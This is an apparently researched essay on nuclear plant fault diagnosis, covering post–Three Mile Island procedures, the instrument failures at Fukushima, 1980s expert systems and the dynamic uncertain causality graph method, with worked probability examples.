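The adviser and the crew also need to see the whole plant at a glance, which the panels at Three Mile Island made nearly impossible. In *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues describe a safety parameter display system, which shows the smallest set of key readings that gives an overview of the plant's safety and where it is heading. They warn that crews often respond to false alarms and faulty data without checking them, and that people tend to overlook this checking as a formal part of the job. Checking matters more with a clear display, because a crew with fewer readings relies more on each one.

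Later designs gave more of the work to computers. AREVA and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for a proposed British version of the EPR reactor, describes a state-oriented system with six functions. Eight strategies cover accidents that begin with the reactor's cooling circuit closed. If the reactor is badly short of water, for example, the strategy is to inject as much as possible while cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure. A computer continuously works out the plant's state from duplicated measurements, recommends a strategy, and sounds an alarm if the recommendation changes. Operators can open a diagram of the logic that highlights the path to the current recommendation. The recommendation can also change if an operator's mistake worsens the plant's condition.

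The change was slower in some parts of the plant. Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues report that at the Paks plant in Hungary, the procedures for accidents in the spent fuel pool became symptom-based only in 2011.

### Do the new procedures work?

The evidence for these procedures is thinner than their wide adoption suggests. The NRC's *Task I.C*, part of the regulator's programme after the accident, includes an estimate that better plant procedures would cut the frequency of core melting at pressurized water reactors from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. But the analysts assumed a 30 percent fall in human error to get this figure, so it doesn't show whether better procedures would reduce error that much.

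Babcock & Wilcox tested its draft guidelines on a simulator with operators from Arkansas, giving them several failures at once. The inexperienced operators used the guidelines and the veterans did not. The company concluded in its report that the guidelines only organised what experienced operators already did. A less reassuring explanation that also fits the result is that the veterans trusted their habits, as the crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had done.

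The most informative study is *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), which put crews at two plants through deliberately difficult accidents in 38 runs, using the newer written procedures. In two of the four scenarios, the reactor lost its feedwater while a relief valve was also leaking, and the procedures gave no help in finding the leak. Most crews found it anyway by noticing that the reactor's pressure and water level were changing more than their own cooling of the plant could explain. Two crews put the changes down to the cooling and decided against starting the safety injection, although the valve was leaking.

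In one scenario, the crews restored the feedwater and then returned, as instructed, to an earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have undone what the crews had just achieved, and most of the crews correctly skipped them. In another scenario, a procedure contained the relevant guidance, but some crews could not reach it by following the written instructions from one procedure to the next. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced operators' need to diagnose in real time but had not removed it.

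About 10 percent of crews, including at least one in every scenario, had trouble finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. If that was four runs out of 38, the true rate could be from about 3 to 25 percent, and many of the runs were by the same crews. The study also had no comparison group using only event-based procedures, so it cannot show how much the new procedures helped. It does show that crews following the new procedures still need to understand the plant.

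### Fukushima Daiichi

All of these approaches rely on readings from the plant instead of knowledge of the fault. In the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, on 11 March 2011, the operators lost those readings. The plant's reactors were boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel itself, so the main reading is the water level above the fuel. A tsunami flooded the plant, and Units 1 and 2 lost both their main electricity and the battery power that ran the instruments. The crew could name the fault, since they knew that a flood had cut off the power, but they could not tell which functions they still had.

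Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Its valves had closed when the power failed, and the control room had lost the indicators that would have shown this. For hours, managers outside the control room believed the condenser was working. Workers connected batteries to the instruments, and at 9:19 p.m. the gauge showed water about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. TEPCO, the plant's owner, later calculated that the water had fallen below the top of the fuel about three hours before that reading.

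The gauge measured the water level by comparing the pressure of the water in the vessel with that of a reference column of water in a pipe outside it. Heat had boiled away part of the reference column, so the difference between the two pressures shrank, as it would if the vessel were fuller, and the gauge read too high. When workers recalibrated it in May, it showed the water more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel. A status tree that used the uncorrected reading would have given a reassuring result during a meltdown.

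The Babcock & Wilcox guidelines, written for a different type of reactor, show how easily engineers could make the assumption that failed at Fukushima. The guidelines assumed throughout that the instruments would read correctly, apart from errors already allowed for, and stressed how much the display depended on this. They also at first excluded floods and fires that disable several systems at once, as too remote to consider. They later argued that they covered these to some extent because a flood would show up in the symptoms, but that is true only while the instruments work.

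Success paths can also fail together. If two ways of cooling a core depend on the same electricity supply, losing that supply disables both, and a flood that reaches the switchboards can disable several paths at once. The IAEA's examples treat electrical supply as a function in its own right, so operators at least monitor it. But no procedure can restore a function when every path to it has failed. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers had recognised this, and thought it was more useful to ask how to design, place and protect equipment before a flood than what the operator should do during one.

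## What became of the expert systems built after Three Mile Island?

The new procedures let operators protect the core without identifying the fault, but engineers also tried to build programs that would identify it. Most of these programs were never used outside the laboratory or the training simulator. The few that reached control rooms mainly sorted alarms or monitored one part of the plant.

### Disturbance analysis

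Sillamaa and Acchione's *Disturbance Analysis in Nuclear Power Plants* defines disturbance analysis as any systematic procedure that helps an operator answer the question "What has failed?" Work on it began well before the Three Mile Island accident. From 1968, a computer at Britain's Oldbury plant analysed patterns of alarms, and Wylfa and Hinkley Point B later installed similar ones. *Procedures and Systems for Assisting an Operator* (1980), the proceedings of a meeting that the German reactor-safety company GRS hosted in December 1979, describes two more ambitious systems.

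The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American utilities, had commissioned one of these systems in 1976. The reactor vendor Combustion Engineering and a partner company built it and connected it to a training simulator. The program sampled 98 signals once a second and compared them with upper and lower limits. When a signal crossed a limit, the program searched cause-consequence trees that engineers had drawn. Each tree held the readings that a disturbance should produce, their expected order and the shortest time between them. If the readings matched part of a tree, the program displayed the likely cause, the next consequence and sometimes a suggested action.

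If the sensor for the water level in a steam generator fails and reads too high, the automatic controller cuts the feedwater, so less water enters than leaves as steam, and the real level falls until the reactor shuts down. The program detected the mismatch between the two flows, identified the failed sensor and advised the operator to open the feedwater valve by hand. It could also tolerate one reading that contradicted the rest of a tree by treating that sensor as faulty.

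The engineers identified 63 possible disturbances in the feedwater system and one cooling-water system, wrote trees for 25 and tested nine thoroughly. The cooling-water system was much easier to model. In the feedwater system, the controller changes the flow in response to the water level, and the new flow changes the level again. A tree cannot represent such a loop.

Operators from several utilities then handled the nine disturbances with and without the program. The program gave them extra seconds when the reactor would otherwise have shut down within a minute, and extra minutes when the shutdown was five to eight minutes away. Results varied widely between operators, and the team sought only rough indications.

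The team also simulated an accident like Three Mile Island, with the emergency feedwater valves misaligned and the relief valve stuck open. The program displayed messages about both faults and a warning that the water was too close to boiling, which was information the crew needed in 1979. But the engineers wrote the logic after the accident and knew which faults they would simulate, so the test shows only that the program could diagnose an accident that someone had foreseen.

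GRS and the Norwegian Institutt for Atomenergi developed the other system, STAR, and installed it at the Grafenrheinfeld plant in Germany while the plant was under construction. STAR's diagrams covered about 700 events in five systems outside the reactor, such as the main feedwater pumps.

One diagram concerned a heater that warms water on its way to the steam generators. The plant had no instrument that could detect a broken tube in this heater. If the heater's drain pump was off and its water level passed a first limit, STAR inferred either a broken tube or the loss of one degassing unit, which the diagram did not distinguish. At a second limit, the control system was supposed to bypass the heater. The computer had no signal to show whether the bypass had worked, so STAR displayed a question that the operator could answer with yes, no or "I do not know". If the bypass had failed, the level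 would reach a third limit, and the condensate pumps and eventually the feedwater pumps would stop.

STAR's developers thought the diagrams were rough but adequate. Whether they were valid was, they admitted, difficult to say.

### How REACTOR worked

Expert systems offered a more flexible way to use the same sort of knowledge. They store it as separate if–then rules, which a general program called an inference engine combines as needed, so an engineer can add a rule without rewriting the program. Nelson's *REACTOR* (1982) described one under development at EG&G Idaho, a research firm. It compared a reactor crew to a doctor, because a healthy reactor needs little care but an emergency requires quick diagnosis and treatment, and a mistake in either can have severe consequences.

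The five rules below are invented and much simplified, but they show how such a program would handle a coolant leak.

1. If the pressure in the closed circuit is falling and the water in it is not cooling down, then the circuit is losing water.
2. If the circuit is losing water and the steam is radioactive, then a steam-generator tube has ruptured.
3. If the circuit is losing water and the pressure in the containment building is rising, then the leak is inside the building.
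4. If the leak is inside the building and the drain pipe from the relief valve is hot, then the relief valve is stuck open.
5. If the leak is inside the building and the drain pipe is not hot, then a pipe has broken.

In forward reasoning, the program works from readings to a fault. For example, if the pressure falls while the temperature holds steady, rule 1 applies, and the program records that the circuit is losing water. It can then try rules 2 and 3. If the steam is not radioactive but the pressure in the containment building is rising, rule 3 puts the leak inside the building. Rules 4 and 5 both need the temperature of the drain pipe. If the program has no reading for it, it requests one from the operator, and if the operator types in 230°F, rule 4 identifies the stuck valve.

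The program can also reason backward from a suspected fault. To check for a ruptured tube, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 2, which requires a loss of water and radioactive steam. It establishes the loss with rule 1, finds no radioactivity and rejects that diagnosis. The operator therefore has to supply only the readings that bear on the suspected fault.

These rules link the hot drain pipe to the falling pressure, a connection the crew at Three Mile Island did not make. But the diagnosis depends on rule 1, which, like a status tree, might have included the vendor's mistake about the pressurizer if it had been written in 1978. If rule 1 had required a falling level, the program would have stopped at the first step.

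Nelson combined the recognition of particular accidents with the function-oriented approach of the new procedures by using the response tree, a chart of the ways a plant's equipment can perform a safety function. For example, a plant may have two pumps that can inject water into the reactor, one powered by supply A and the other by supply B. If supply A fails, the operator doesn't need to know why, because the tree excludes the first pump and points to the second, along with the valves that must be open for its water to reach the core.

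### Networks, hierarchies and confidence levels

William Underwood of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented a different design at the same 1982 conference as Nelson. His program represented a pressurized water reactor as a network of normal and abnormal events, and interpreted readings by finding where they fitted in the network. An engineer records each link between a cause and an effect once in such a network, and the program can use that link both to look for causes and to predict effects. The program was experimental, and its worked examples came from Three Mile Island, so the answers were already known, as in EPRI's test.

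*A Generic Task Approach to a Real Time Nuclear Power Plant* (Hajek, Miller and colleagues, 1988) described an aid under development at Ohio State University. It linked three expert systems: one to monitor the plant, one to diagnose faults and check sensors, and one to choose procedures and check that each step worked. The diagnostic system arranged faults in a hierarchy from general to specific. It rated each fault from −3 (rejected) to 3 (established), and considered specific faults only if the general fault above them fitted the readings.

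In their example, the water level in a boiling water reactor falls because a valve has opened by mistake and is diverting feedwater. The controller fails to compensate, and the flow sensor on the diverted line has also failed. The program rejects a loss-of-coolant accident because the pressure around the reactor is not rising, and skips every fault listed under that type of accident. It accepts the more general fault of a change in the amount of water and works down to the open valve, marking the diagnosis to show that a sensor may be wrong. It then replaces the suspect flow reading with the value expected from an open valve, runs again, and reaches the same diagnosis without the mark.

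Pruning the hierarchy makes the search fast, but if the program wrongly rejects a general fault, it never checks the correct specific fault beneath it. Replacing readings is also risky, because a program with a wrong diagnosis could discard the one reading that contradicts the diagnosis.

Hajek and colleagues tested the diagnostic system on data from the training simulator of the Perry plant in Ohio and found it effective for faults in the coolant system. However, they had also used simulator runs to work out what readings each fault should produce, so the system was partly recognising examples that its developers had already studied.

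*An Expert System Approach for Safety Diagnosis* (Erdmann and Sun, 1988) describes a narrower system, which needed only 70 rules because it covered only disturbances related to the integrated control system of Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Erdmann and Sun took much of its knowledge from probabilistic risk analysis, which maps the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. The program displayed messages and a diagram of the sequence as simulated accidents unfolded. They built it for a composite reactor, so any real plant would have needed its own version.

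*CATALisp* (1988), a conference paper from Texas A&M University, describes a program for diagnosing several failures at once. The program combined a library of typical patterns of readings with a qualitative model of the plant, which represents how the parts affect one another without exact numbers. It used both to calculate how confident the operator could be that the plant was in each possible state. The model should help with combined failures, since nobody can store a pattern for every combination. By 1988 the program had a version for one make of computer, and the developers were writing versions for two others.

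### Did these programs help operators?

The few experiments with operators gave mixed results. In 1983 EG&G asked 28 reactor operators to line up pipes and valves so that coolant would reach a simulated reactor and stop its temperature rising. According to *Response tree evaluation*, the experiment did not show that operators performed better with the response tree than without it. A 1985 report, also titled *Response tree evaluation*, describes a second experiment, in which EG&G tested an automated version on trained operators. In 1985 the developers still called the system a prototype in *Experimental applications of an expert system to operator problem solving*.

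A later experiment was more encouraging. In 1991 researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested DISKET, a rule-based system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, on a full simulator of a pressurized water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that operators made better diagnoses with it. The results may differ because DISKET helped operators find the fault, while the response tree in the earlier experiment helped them choose equipment. Neither experiment could show how a program would deal with an unlisted fault, because experimenters can simulate only the faults they have thought of.

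### Where the rules came from

The medical program MYCIN drew its rules from specialists who had treated many infections. Nobody had comparable experience of loss-of-coolant accidents, so much of the expert knowledge about reactors consisted of engineers' predictions. STAR's engineers worked from circuit diagrams, reports of past disturbances, plant start-up results, and experience building simulators. Several specialists then checked each diagram. EPRI's team concluded that writing the disturbance models was the most expensive part of the work, though similar plants might share the cost. STAR's developers warned that no general-purpose model would fit all plants.

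In the *New York Times* the week before the conference, Pollack (1982) quoted S. Jerrold Kaplan of Teknowledge, a company that designed expert systems. Kaplan said that people had difficulty imagining a program that could make a mistake without having a bug. A program that copies an expert perfectly will also copy the expert's errors, and Kaplan thought this could make such programs hard to accept.

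Ordinary programming errors were also a worry. John Gabriel, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, did not want responsibility for software that could do billions of dollars of damage. Leo Beltracchi, who worked on human factors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, feared that operators would depend on the program: "One has to worry about who's in control, the operator or the computer." The operators in EPRI's test did check the program's messages against the instruments before acting. But the tool was new to them and the test was short, and people may check less once a program has been right for years.

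### Rules that nobody could maintain or verify

By 1996, when the IAEA held a meeting on the subject in Manchester, engineers had more practical experience, and new problems had appeared. *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (IAEA, 1998), which came out of that meeting, warned that the number of rules may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty yes-or-no readings, for example, can occur in more than a million combinations. A few rules can cover many of these combinations, but an engineer who adds a rule has to consider how it will interact with the others.

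Some earlier systems let plant staff enter their own rules about causes and effects, so that the plant would not need specialist programmers, known as knowledge engineers. But the rule language was complex, the interface was poor, and every rule had to go through elaborate quality checks, so plant engineers ended up becoming knowledge engineers themselves.

Expert systems also slowed down as their knowledge grew, which was a problem when they had to keep up with a running plant. Faster computers have since removed much of this problem. Verification was harder to solve, and the Manchester participants knew of no fully developed, reliable method for checking that an expert system was built correctly and gave the right answers. They judged that expert systems and neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, were not yet mature enough for emergencies. They also thought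 regulators were unlikely to accept such programs as part of a safety system.

Some of the trouble was carelessness. An earlier IAEA meeting, in 1988, had found that developers were often casual about quality control, without justification. The meeting's report, *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), called for the same standards as for conventional software.

### Which systems reached control rooms

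The 1988 meeting listed about 40 expert systems for nuclear plants and concluded that most of the countries committed to the technology were still building prototypes. The table shows how far some of the systems got, including two not mentioned earlier.

| System | What it covered | Furthest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| British alarm analysis | Alarms at three plants | Installed by 1979 |
| Savannah River alarm analysis | Alarms at a US government plant making material for nuclear weapons | In use by 1982 |
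| STAR | Five systems outside the reactor | Pilot installation at Grafenrheinfeld |
| EXTRA | Electrical supply at a French plant | Installation dated to early 1989 |
| EPRI's disturbance analysis | Feedwater and cooling water | Training simulator |
| Response tree | Lining up equipment to cool the core | Experiments with operators |
| Ohio State aid | Faults in the coolant and feedwater systems | Simulator data |
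| DISKET | Diagnosis in a pressurized water reactor | Experiment on a full simulator |

The systems in control rooms had narrow jobs, and the Savannah River and British ones analysed alarms but were not expert systems in Nelson's sense. Regulators gave utilities little reason to go further. In July 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a rule that required plants to install displays of their most important safety readings but did not require the displays to analyse anything. According to Pollack, neither the commission nor the main reactor manufacturers had yet thought seriously about systems as complex as Nelson's.

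Expert systems found more use in maintenance and monitoring. The list from 1988 includes programs for diagnosing turbine vibration and for choosing which fuel channel to refill next in a Canadian reactor. By 1996 several countries had also developed programs that monitored the water chemistry or detected loose parts by sound. These problems recur, and a specialist usually has time to check the answer, so mistakes in the rules are easier to find and do less harm.

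It is unclear how long STAR remained in use or how much the Grafenrheinfeld operators relied on it. Its developers wrote that only a long-term evaluation would show whether the expected gains in safety were real. Such evaluations are hard to find for any of these systems, as are documented cases of one diagnosing a serious fault at a working reactor. The lack of such cases is weak evidence against the systems, because serious faults are so rare. At the American rate, a program installed at a single plant to recognise steam-generator tube ruptures would run for about 690 years, on average, before one occurred.

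## How can a causal graph diagnose a fault that has never occurred?

A causal graph can diagnose a fault that has never occurred because engineers can work out beforehand what the fault would do. They draw an arrow from the fault to each reading it should disturb and give the arrow a probability. Most expert systems of the 1980s stored this sort of knowledge in if–then rules, which work poorly when a reading fits several faults. With a causal graph, a program can use Bayes' rule to compare how likely those faults are.

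### The stuck valve as a calculation

Suppose a plant's relief valve has never stuck open. The pressure in the closed circuit is now low and the water level in the pressurizer is high, as at Three Mile Island. The plant's engineers have listed three faults that could be the cause. For each fault they have estimated a prior, which is how likely the fault was before anyone looked at the instruments, and two likelihoods, which are how likely each reading would be if the fault were present. The numbers are made up.

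| Fault | Prior | Low pressure, given the fault | High level, given the fault | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck relief valve | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01440 | 91% |
| Leak from a water-filled pipe | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00045 | 3% |
| Overfilling | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.00090 | 6% |

Each product is the fault's prior times its two likelihoods. The three products add up to 0.01575, and dividing each by this total gives the probability of that fault. Only the stuck valve explains both the low pressure and the high level, because a pipe leak hardly ever causes a high level and overfilling doesn't explain the low pressure.

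The calculation uses no recorded case of a stuck valve. The valve's likelihoods come from the physics of a leak at the top of the pressurizer, and the prior could come from tests of similar valves or, if there are none, from judgement.

The diagnosis depends only on the ratios between the priors. Dividing all three by 1,000 leaves the valve at 91 percent, because the factor cancels. The engineers can therefore do without the valve's actual failure rate if they know that it sticks about as often as operators overfill the circuit and twice as often as a pipe leaks. These ratios do have to be roughly right. If the valve's prior were ten times smaller and the others stayed the same, its probability would fall to 52 percent.

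### When an arrow is missing

Suppose the engineers shared the old Babcock & Wilcox belief that level and pressure fall together in any leak. They would not draw an arrow from the stuck valve to a high level. The likelihood of a high level given a stuck valve would then be 0.05, the chance of seeing one for an unrelated reason. The product for the stuck valve would drop to 0.0009 and its probability to 40 percent, the same as for overfilling. The arithmetic would still be correct, but the crew would have as much reason from the program's output to cut the injection as to look for an open valve.

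An imprecise number causes a much smaller error than a missing arrow. If the engineers had drawn the arrow but given it 0.4 instead of 0.8, the valve would still have a probability of 84 percent.

More evidence can make up for a missing arrow if it is more likely under one fault than under the others. Suppose the drain pipe from the valve is hot, which has a likelihood of 0.9 if the valve is stuck and 0.05 otherwise. The graph without the arrow then gives a stuck valve a probability of 92 percent. But at Three Mile Island a small leak had kept the pipe hot for weeks, so a hot pipe was about equally likely under all three faults. With a likelihood of 0.9 for each of them, the probability of a stuck valve stays at 40 percent.

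### Bayesian networks and the size of their tables

The best-known kind of causal graph is the Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states. Zhao, Wang and Golay (2023), in *Bayesian Network–Based Fault Diagnostic System*, built such networks from operating data and expert judgement for a centrifugal pump and an electric motor of the kinds that nuclear plants use.

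These tables grow quickly. *Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Zhang, 2012) gives the example of a variable with five states and five causes, each of which also has five states. The causes can combine in 3,125 ways, so the table needs 15,625 numbers. Too few accidents have occurred to estimate these numbers from data, and no expert could supply them all by hand.

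One shortcut, the noisy-OR rule, assumes that each cause independently has its own chance of producing the effect. If one cause sets off an alarm with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.6, the alarm stays silent only when both fail to trigger it. These two probabilities are therefore enough to calculate the chance that it sounds when both causes are present, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72.

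The noisy-OR rule suits an effect with one abnormal state, such as an alarm that is on. A pressure or temperature can be abnormal in two directions, each with its own causes. In Zhang's example, a coolant leak makes the inside of a refrigerator too warm with probability 0.6, and a failed temperature sensor makes it too cold with probability 0.8. If both faults occur, these probabilities add up to 1.4, which is impossible. The usual fix is to scale them down to add up to 1, giving 0.43 and 0.57. But 0.3 and 0.4 would scale to the same values, so the scaling loses part of the experts' estimates.

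### DUCG and its weighted arrows

Zhang proposed the Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph (DUCG) for this problem. He had worked on diagnosing reactor faults since at least 1991, and the Guangdong Nuclear Power Group, a Chinese utility, helped to pay for the 2012 paper. In *Methodology and real-world applications of dynamic uncertain causality graph for clinical diagnosis*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that the method had to diagnose faults that had never happened, because operators have to do the same, and argue that learning from data cannot do this.

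A DUCG contains four main kinds of element:

- Root causes are the faults the program chooses between, each with a prior.
- Observed variables are readings such as a pressure, with states such as normal, low and high. A reading can also be a cause of other readings.
- Default causes stand for unknown or unspecified reasons why a reading might be abnormal.
- Logic gates represent combinations, such as an effect that needs two causes at once.

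Each arrow carries two kinds of number. The first, *a*, is the probability that the cause would, by itself, produce a given state of the effect. In the graph of China's Ningde plant, for example, Bu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *A platform for causal knowledge representation and inference in industrial fault diagnosis*, show an arrow with the value 0.9 for the chance that a failure of one condensate pump lowers the outlet pressure of another. The second number, *r*, is a weight for the causal link as a whole. It is 1 if the expert is sure that the link exists, and lower if there is doubt. When several causes are present, the probability of a particular state X is

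Pr(X) = Σ (rᵢ / r) × aᵢ

where the sum runs over the causes and *r* is the total of their weights. This is a weighted average. In the refrigerator, with equal weights, each fault counts for half. The inside is too warm with probability 0.3 and too cold with probability 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for a normal temperature. The three add up to 1 without any scaling.

Zhang's variable with five causes now needs 130 numbers instead of 15,625. Each of the five arrows needs 25 numbers (five cause states times five effect states), and there are five weights.

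Experts can also leave out many of these numbers. To calculate the chance that the refrigerator is too warm, the program uses only the numbers for "too warm", so the ones for "too cold" can stay blank. Experts also rarely need to describe what a normal reading causes. In a Bayesian network, a gap like this would leave a table incomplete. Being able to leave gaps helps with rare faults, because an engineer may know well how a leak lowers the pressure but not how likely it is to leave the pressure normal.

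### What the averaging costs

When two causes of different strengths can produce the same effect, averaging makes the effect less likely than the stronger cause alone would. For example, with equal weights, causes that produce a low pressure with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 produce it together with probability 0.45. DUCG can use the noisy-OR rule for effects with one abnormal state, so the problem mainly affects readings that can be abnormal in more than one way. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that this version of DUCG goes somewhat beyond probability theory.

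Leaving out numbers can also distort the result. In Zhang's example, a burglar alarm has gone off without an earthquake, and the possible causes are an intruder, a rat or something unknown. The model gives the rat half the weight on each sensor even when there is no rat, which weakens the intruder's calculated effect. Zhang calculates a probability of 75 percent for the intruder and 18 percent for the unknown cause. These don't have to add up to 100 because the causes can occur together. If absent causes had no weight, the same numbers would give about 83 percent and 6 percent.

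Another published illustration of the method has the opposite problem. Its total weight depends on which state of a reading the program is calculating, and two mutually exclusive states get probabilities of 0.5 and 0.667, which add up to more than 1.

In the alarm example, the intruder ranks first either way. The developers rely on this, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact probabilities. That is reasonable when one candidate is far ahead, but less reassuring when a crew has to decide whether an unknown cause is likely enough to investigate.

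### Diagnosis in four steps

A DUCG program starts when a reading becomes abnormal, and works through four steps.

1. **Simplify the graph.** The program deletes arrows that the readings rule out. If the pressure is low, an arrow through which a fault could only raise the pressure goes. So does an arrow to a symptom that appeared before its supposed cause. Faults with no remaining path to an abnormal reading drop out.
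2. **Split the graph by initiating event.** An initiating event is a fault that can start an accident by itself, such as the loss of a feedwater pump. The program makes one smaller graph for each and discards those that cannot explain all the abnormal readings.
3. **Expand the evidence.** The program traces each reading back along the arrows until it reaches root causes, and writes the result as a logical expression.
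4. **Compute the probabilities.** The program replaces each event in the expressions with its probability, and divides the figure for each candidate by the total for all of them.

The split relies on initiating events almost never beginning together. If each of two independent faults occurs once in ten years, both will begin in the same hour about once in 876,000 years. A fault that cannot start an accident on its own, such as a broken backup pump, can stay in the smaller graph alongside the initiating event.

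The third step also prevents double counting. The table for the stuck valve treated the two readings as independent once the fault was known, but the low pressure is part of the reason the level rises. Suppose the graph has an arrow from the stuck valve to low pressure with probability 0.9, and one from low pressure to high level with probability 0.8. If the valve is stuck, the probability of a high level is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Multiplying this by 0.9 for the low pressure would count the first arrow twice. The expanded expression includes the first arrow once, so the product is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.0144, as in the table.

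Normal readings count as evidence too. If a fault should have raised the level but the level is normal, the fault becomes less likely. Many rule-based programs used only the abnormal signals.

Sometimes the first two steps leave one candidate, and the program finishes the diagnosis without using any probabilities. This makes accurate probabilities less important and correct arrows more important, because if a missing arrow cuts a fault's path to a reading, the program may drop that fault from the list.

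### A published case, recomputed

The developers demonstrated these steps on a small graph with numbered variables in place of real equipment. They invented both the graph and the readings, six of which were abnormal. After simplification, two initiating events remained, and either could explain all six abnormal readings. Each event had two possible abnormal states, which gives four candidates. The second column of this table is the probability that the candidate occurs and produces the evidence.

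| Candidate | Joint probability, in ten-millionths | Share within its graph | Weight of the graph | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 4, state 1 | 0.65 | 0.111 | 0.748 | 0.083 |
| Event 4, state 2 | 5.25 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.665 |
| Event 6, state 1 | 0.12 | 0.063 | 0.252 | 0.016 |
| Event 6, state 2 | 1.87 | 0.938 | 0.252 | 0.236 |

A graph's weight measures how well it accounts for the evidence compared with the other graph. The joint probabilities for event 4 add up to 5.90 and those for event 6 to 1.99, so the first graph's weight is 5.90 divided by 7.89, or 0.748. Multiplying this by 0.889 gives 0.665 for the leading candidate. Dividing 5.25 directly by 7.89 gives the same answer, so the weights apply Bayes' rule across separate graphs without adding a new assumption.

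The joint probabilities are tiny because each is a prior multiplied by the probabilities of about a dozen arrows, but only their ratios matter. A normal reading was also relevant to event 6, which might have disturbed it, but not to event 4, which had no remaining connection with it.

In a second invented case, the program discarded one graph because it could not explain two of the abnormal readings. Without any arithmetic, the program narrowed the other graph to one explanation, an initiating event together with a second fault that could not have started the trouble alone.

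### The generators at Lingdong

The largest of the reactor-related tests concerned two turbine generators at the Lingdong plant in China. The graph had 659 variables and 2,852 arrows, and covered 258 ways the generator system could fail. The developers ran 38 experiments on it using real fault records from the plant's information system. They deleted some signals and added some false ones to test whether the program could tolerate these errors.

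In one experiment, six signals were abnormal, including several that measured a bearing's vibration. Simplifying the graph reduced 230 possible root causes to five. The program assigned a probability of 91 percent to a broken retaining ring, which holds the windings in place on the generator's rotor, and 8 percent to broken fan blades. In another experiment, only three signals were abnormal, and the most likely cause, a short circuit in a winding, had a probability of 24 percent.

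The developers judged both diagnoses accurate after comparing them with the plant's maintenance experience and the conclusions of specialists. In the second case, "accurate" can only mean that the right fault came first on the list, since the program assigned it a probability of only 24 percent. Such a list could still help a maintenance engineer with time to inspect the generator, but it would be much less useful to an operator who had to act within minutes.

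Each diagnosis took less than a second on a personal computer. Speed had been a weakness of the older expert systems, and exact calculation can become very slow in large graphs. For complex cases, *A New Inference algorithm of Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph* (2020) describes a method from Zhang's group that estimates the probabilities by sampling.

### The secondary circuit at Ningde

The other main series of tests used Ningde Unit 1's secondary circuit, which supplies steam to the turbine. In *Application of DUCG in Fault Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plant Secondary Loop* (2014), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built an early model and checked it against the plant's simulator. *An Industrial Fault Diagnostic System* (2022), from Zhang's group at Tsinghua University, describes a rebuilt version with 24 root faults, 141 signals and 1,192 arrows.

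The rebuilt system used cubic DUCG, a form of the method that accounts for time. Whenever a new abnormal signal arrives, the program makes a graph for that moment and joins it to the previous graph. This lets it represent feedback, such as the loop between water level and feedwater flow that EPRI's cause-consequence trees could not handle.

The team ran one simulated case for each of the 24 faults, and the program diagnosed all of them correctly. It settled 17 as soon as an abnormal signal appeared. In the other seven, the correct fault ranked first within four rounds of diagnosis.

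In one case, the simulator began to shut down a condensate pump in the 13th second of the run. In the 14th second, the program received its first abnormal signal, low intake pressure at a heater, which 16 faults could have caused. Two seconds later, a signal from another pump narrowed the candidates to two. By the 17th second, only the shutdown of the correct pump could explain all the signals.

All 24 cases came from the simulator, and the people who had built the graph ran the test. Both the graph and the simulator reflect what engineers expect the plant to do, so the test would not reveal a mistake they shared. Babcock & Wilcox's simulator and training had shared such a mistake. The team acknowledged that the verification was incomplete, since it covered one circuit of one plant and used only simulated data. Even 24 successes in 24 cases are compatible with a sizeable error rate. The 24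 faults include a leaking steam-generator tube but not a stuck relief valve on the pressurizer.

The paper also gives a smaller invented example that shows a difficulty with using normal readings early in an accident. At first, one signal was abnormal and another was still normal. The program gave 54 percent to one state of a fault and 33 percent to a more severe-looking state that should usually have disturbed the second signal. When that signal also became abnormal, the figures changed to 15 and 82 percent, and after two more abnormal signals they were 6.5 and 93.5 percent. The early normal reading had counted against what became the leading explanation, though the program corrected its ranking quickly. When a fault's symptoms develop slowly, a crew would need to know that the first ranking is provisional.

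### Where the numbers come from

Experts at Ningde set the strength of each arrow from experience or statistics. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with an Extended Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph* (2022), by researchers at Shanghai University and Tongji University, criticizes using exact numbers for this. Experts with limited information tend to express their judgements in words, and a figure such as 0.9 suggests more precision than they have. The paper proposes letting them use words and representing the uncertainty in those words mathematically.

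This would describe the experts' opinions more faithfully, but other improvements probably matter more. In the stuck-valve example, halving a likelihood worsened the result by 7 percentage points, while leaving out the arrow worsened it by 51. Experts can express doubt only about arrows they have thought of. *An Industrial Fault Diagnostic System* recommends that several experts build each model together and that outsiders audit it, which would help with both missing arrows and doubtful numbers.

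Building the graph is also laborious. Di Maio and Zio (2017), in *Optimization of a dynamic uncertain causality graph for fault diagnosis*, describe the construction as complicated and say that the graph often contains more symptoms than the diagnosis needs. Their Ningde graph had 23 faults and 262 symptoms. They converted it into a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, and searched automatically for a smaller set of symptoms that classified the faults equally well. This reduces computing time, but a symptom that isn't needed to tell the 23 known faults apart might be needed to identify a 24th or to reveal a failed sensor.

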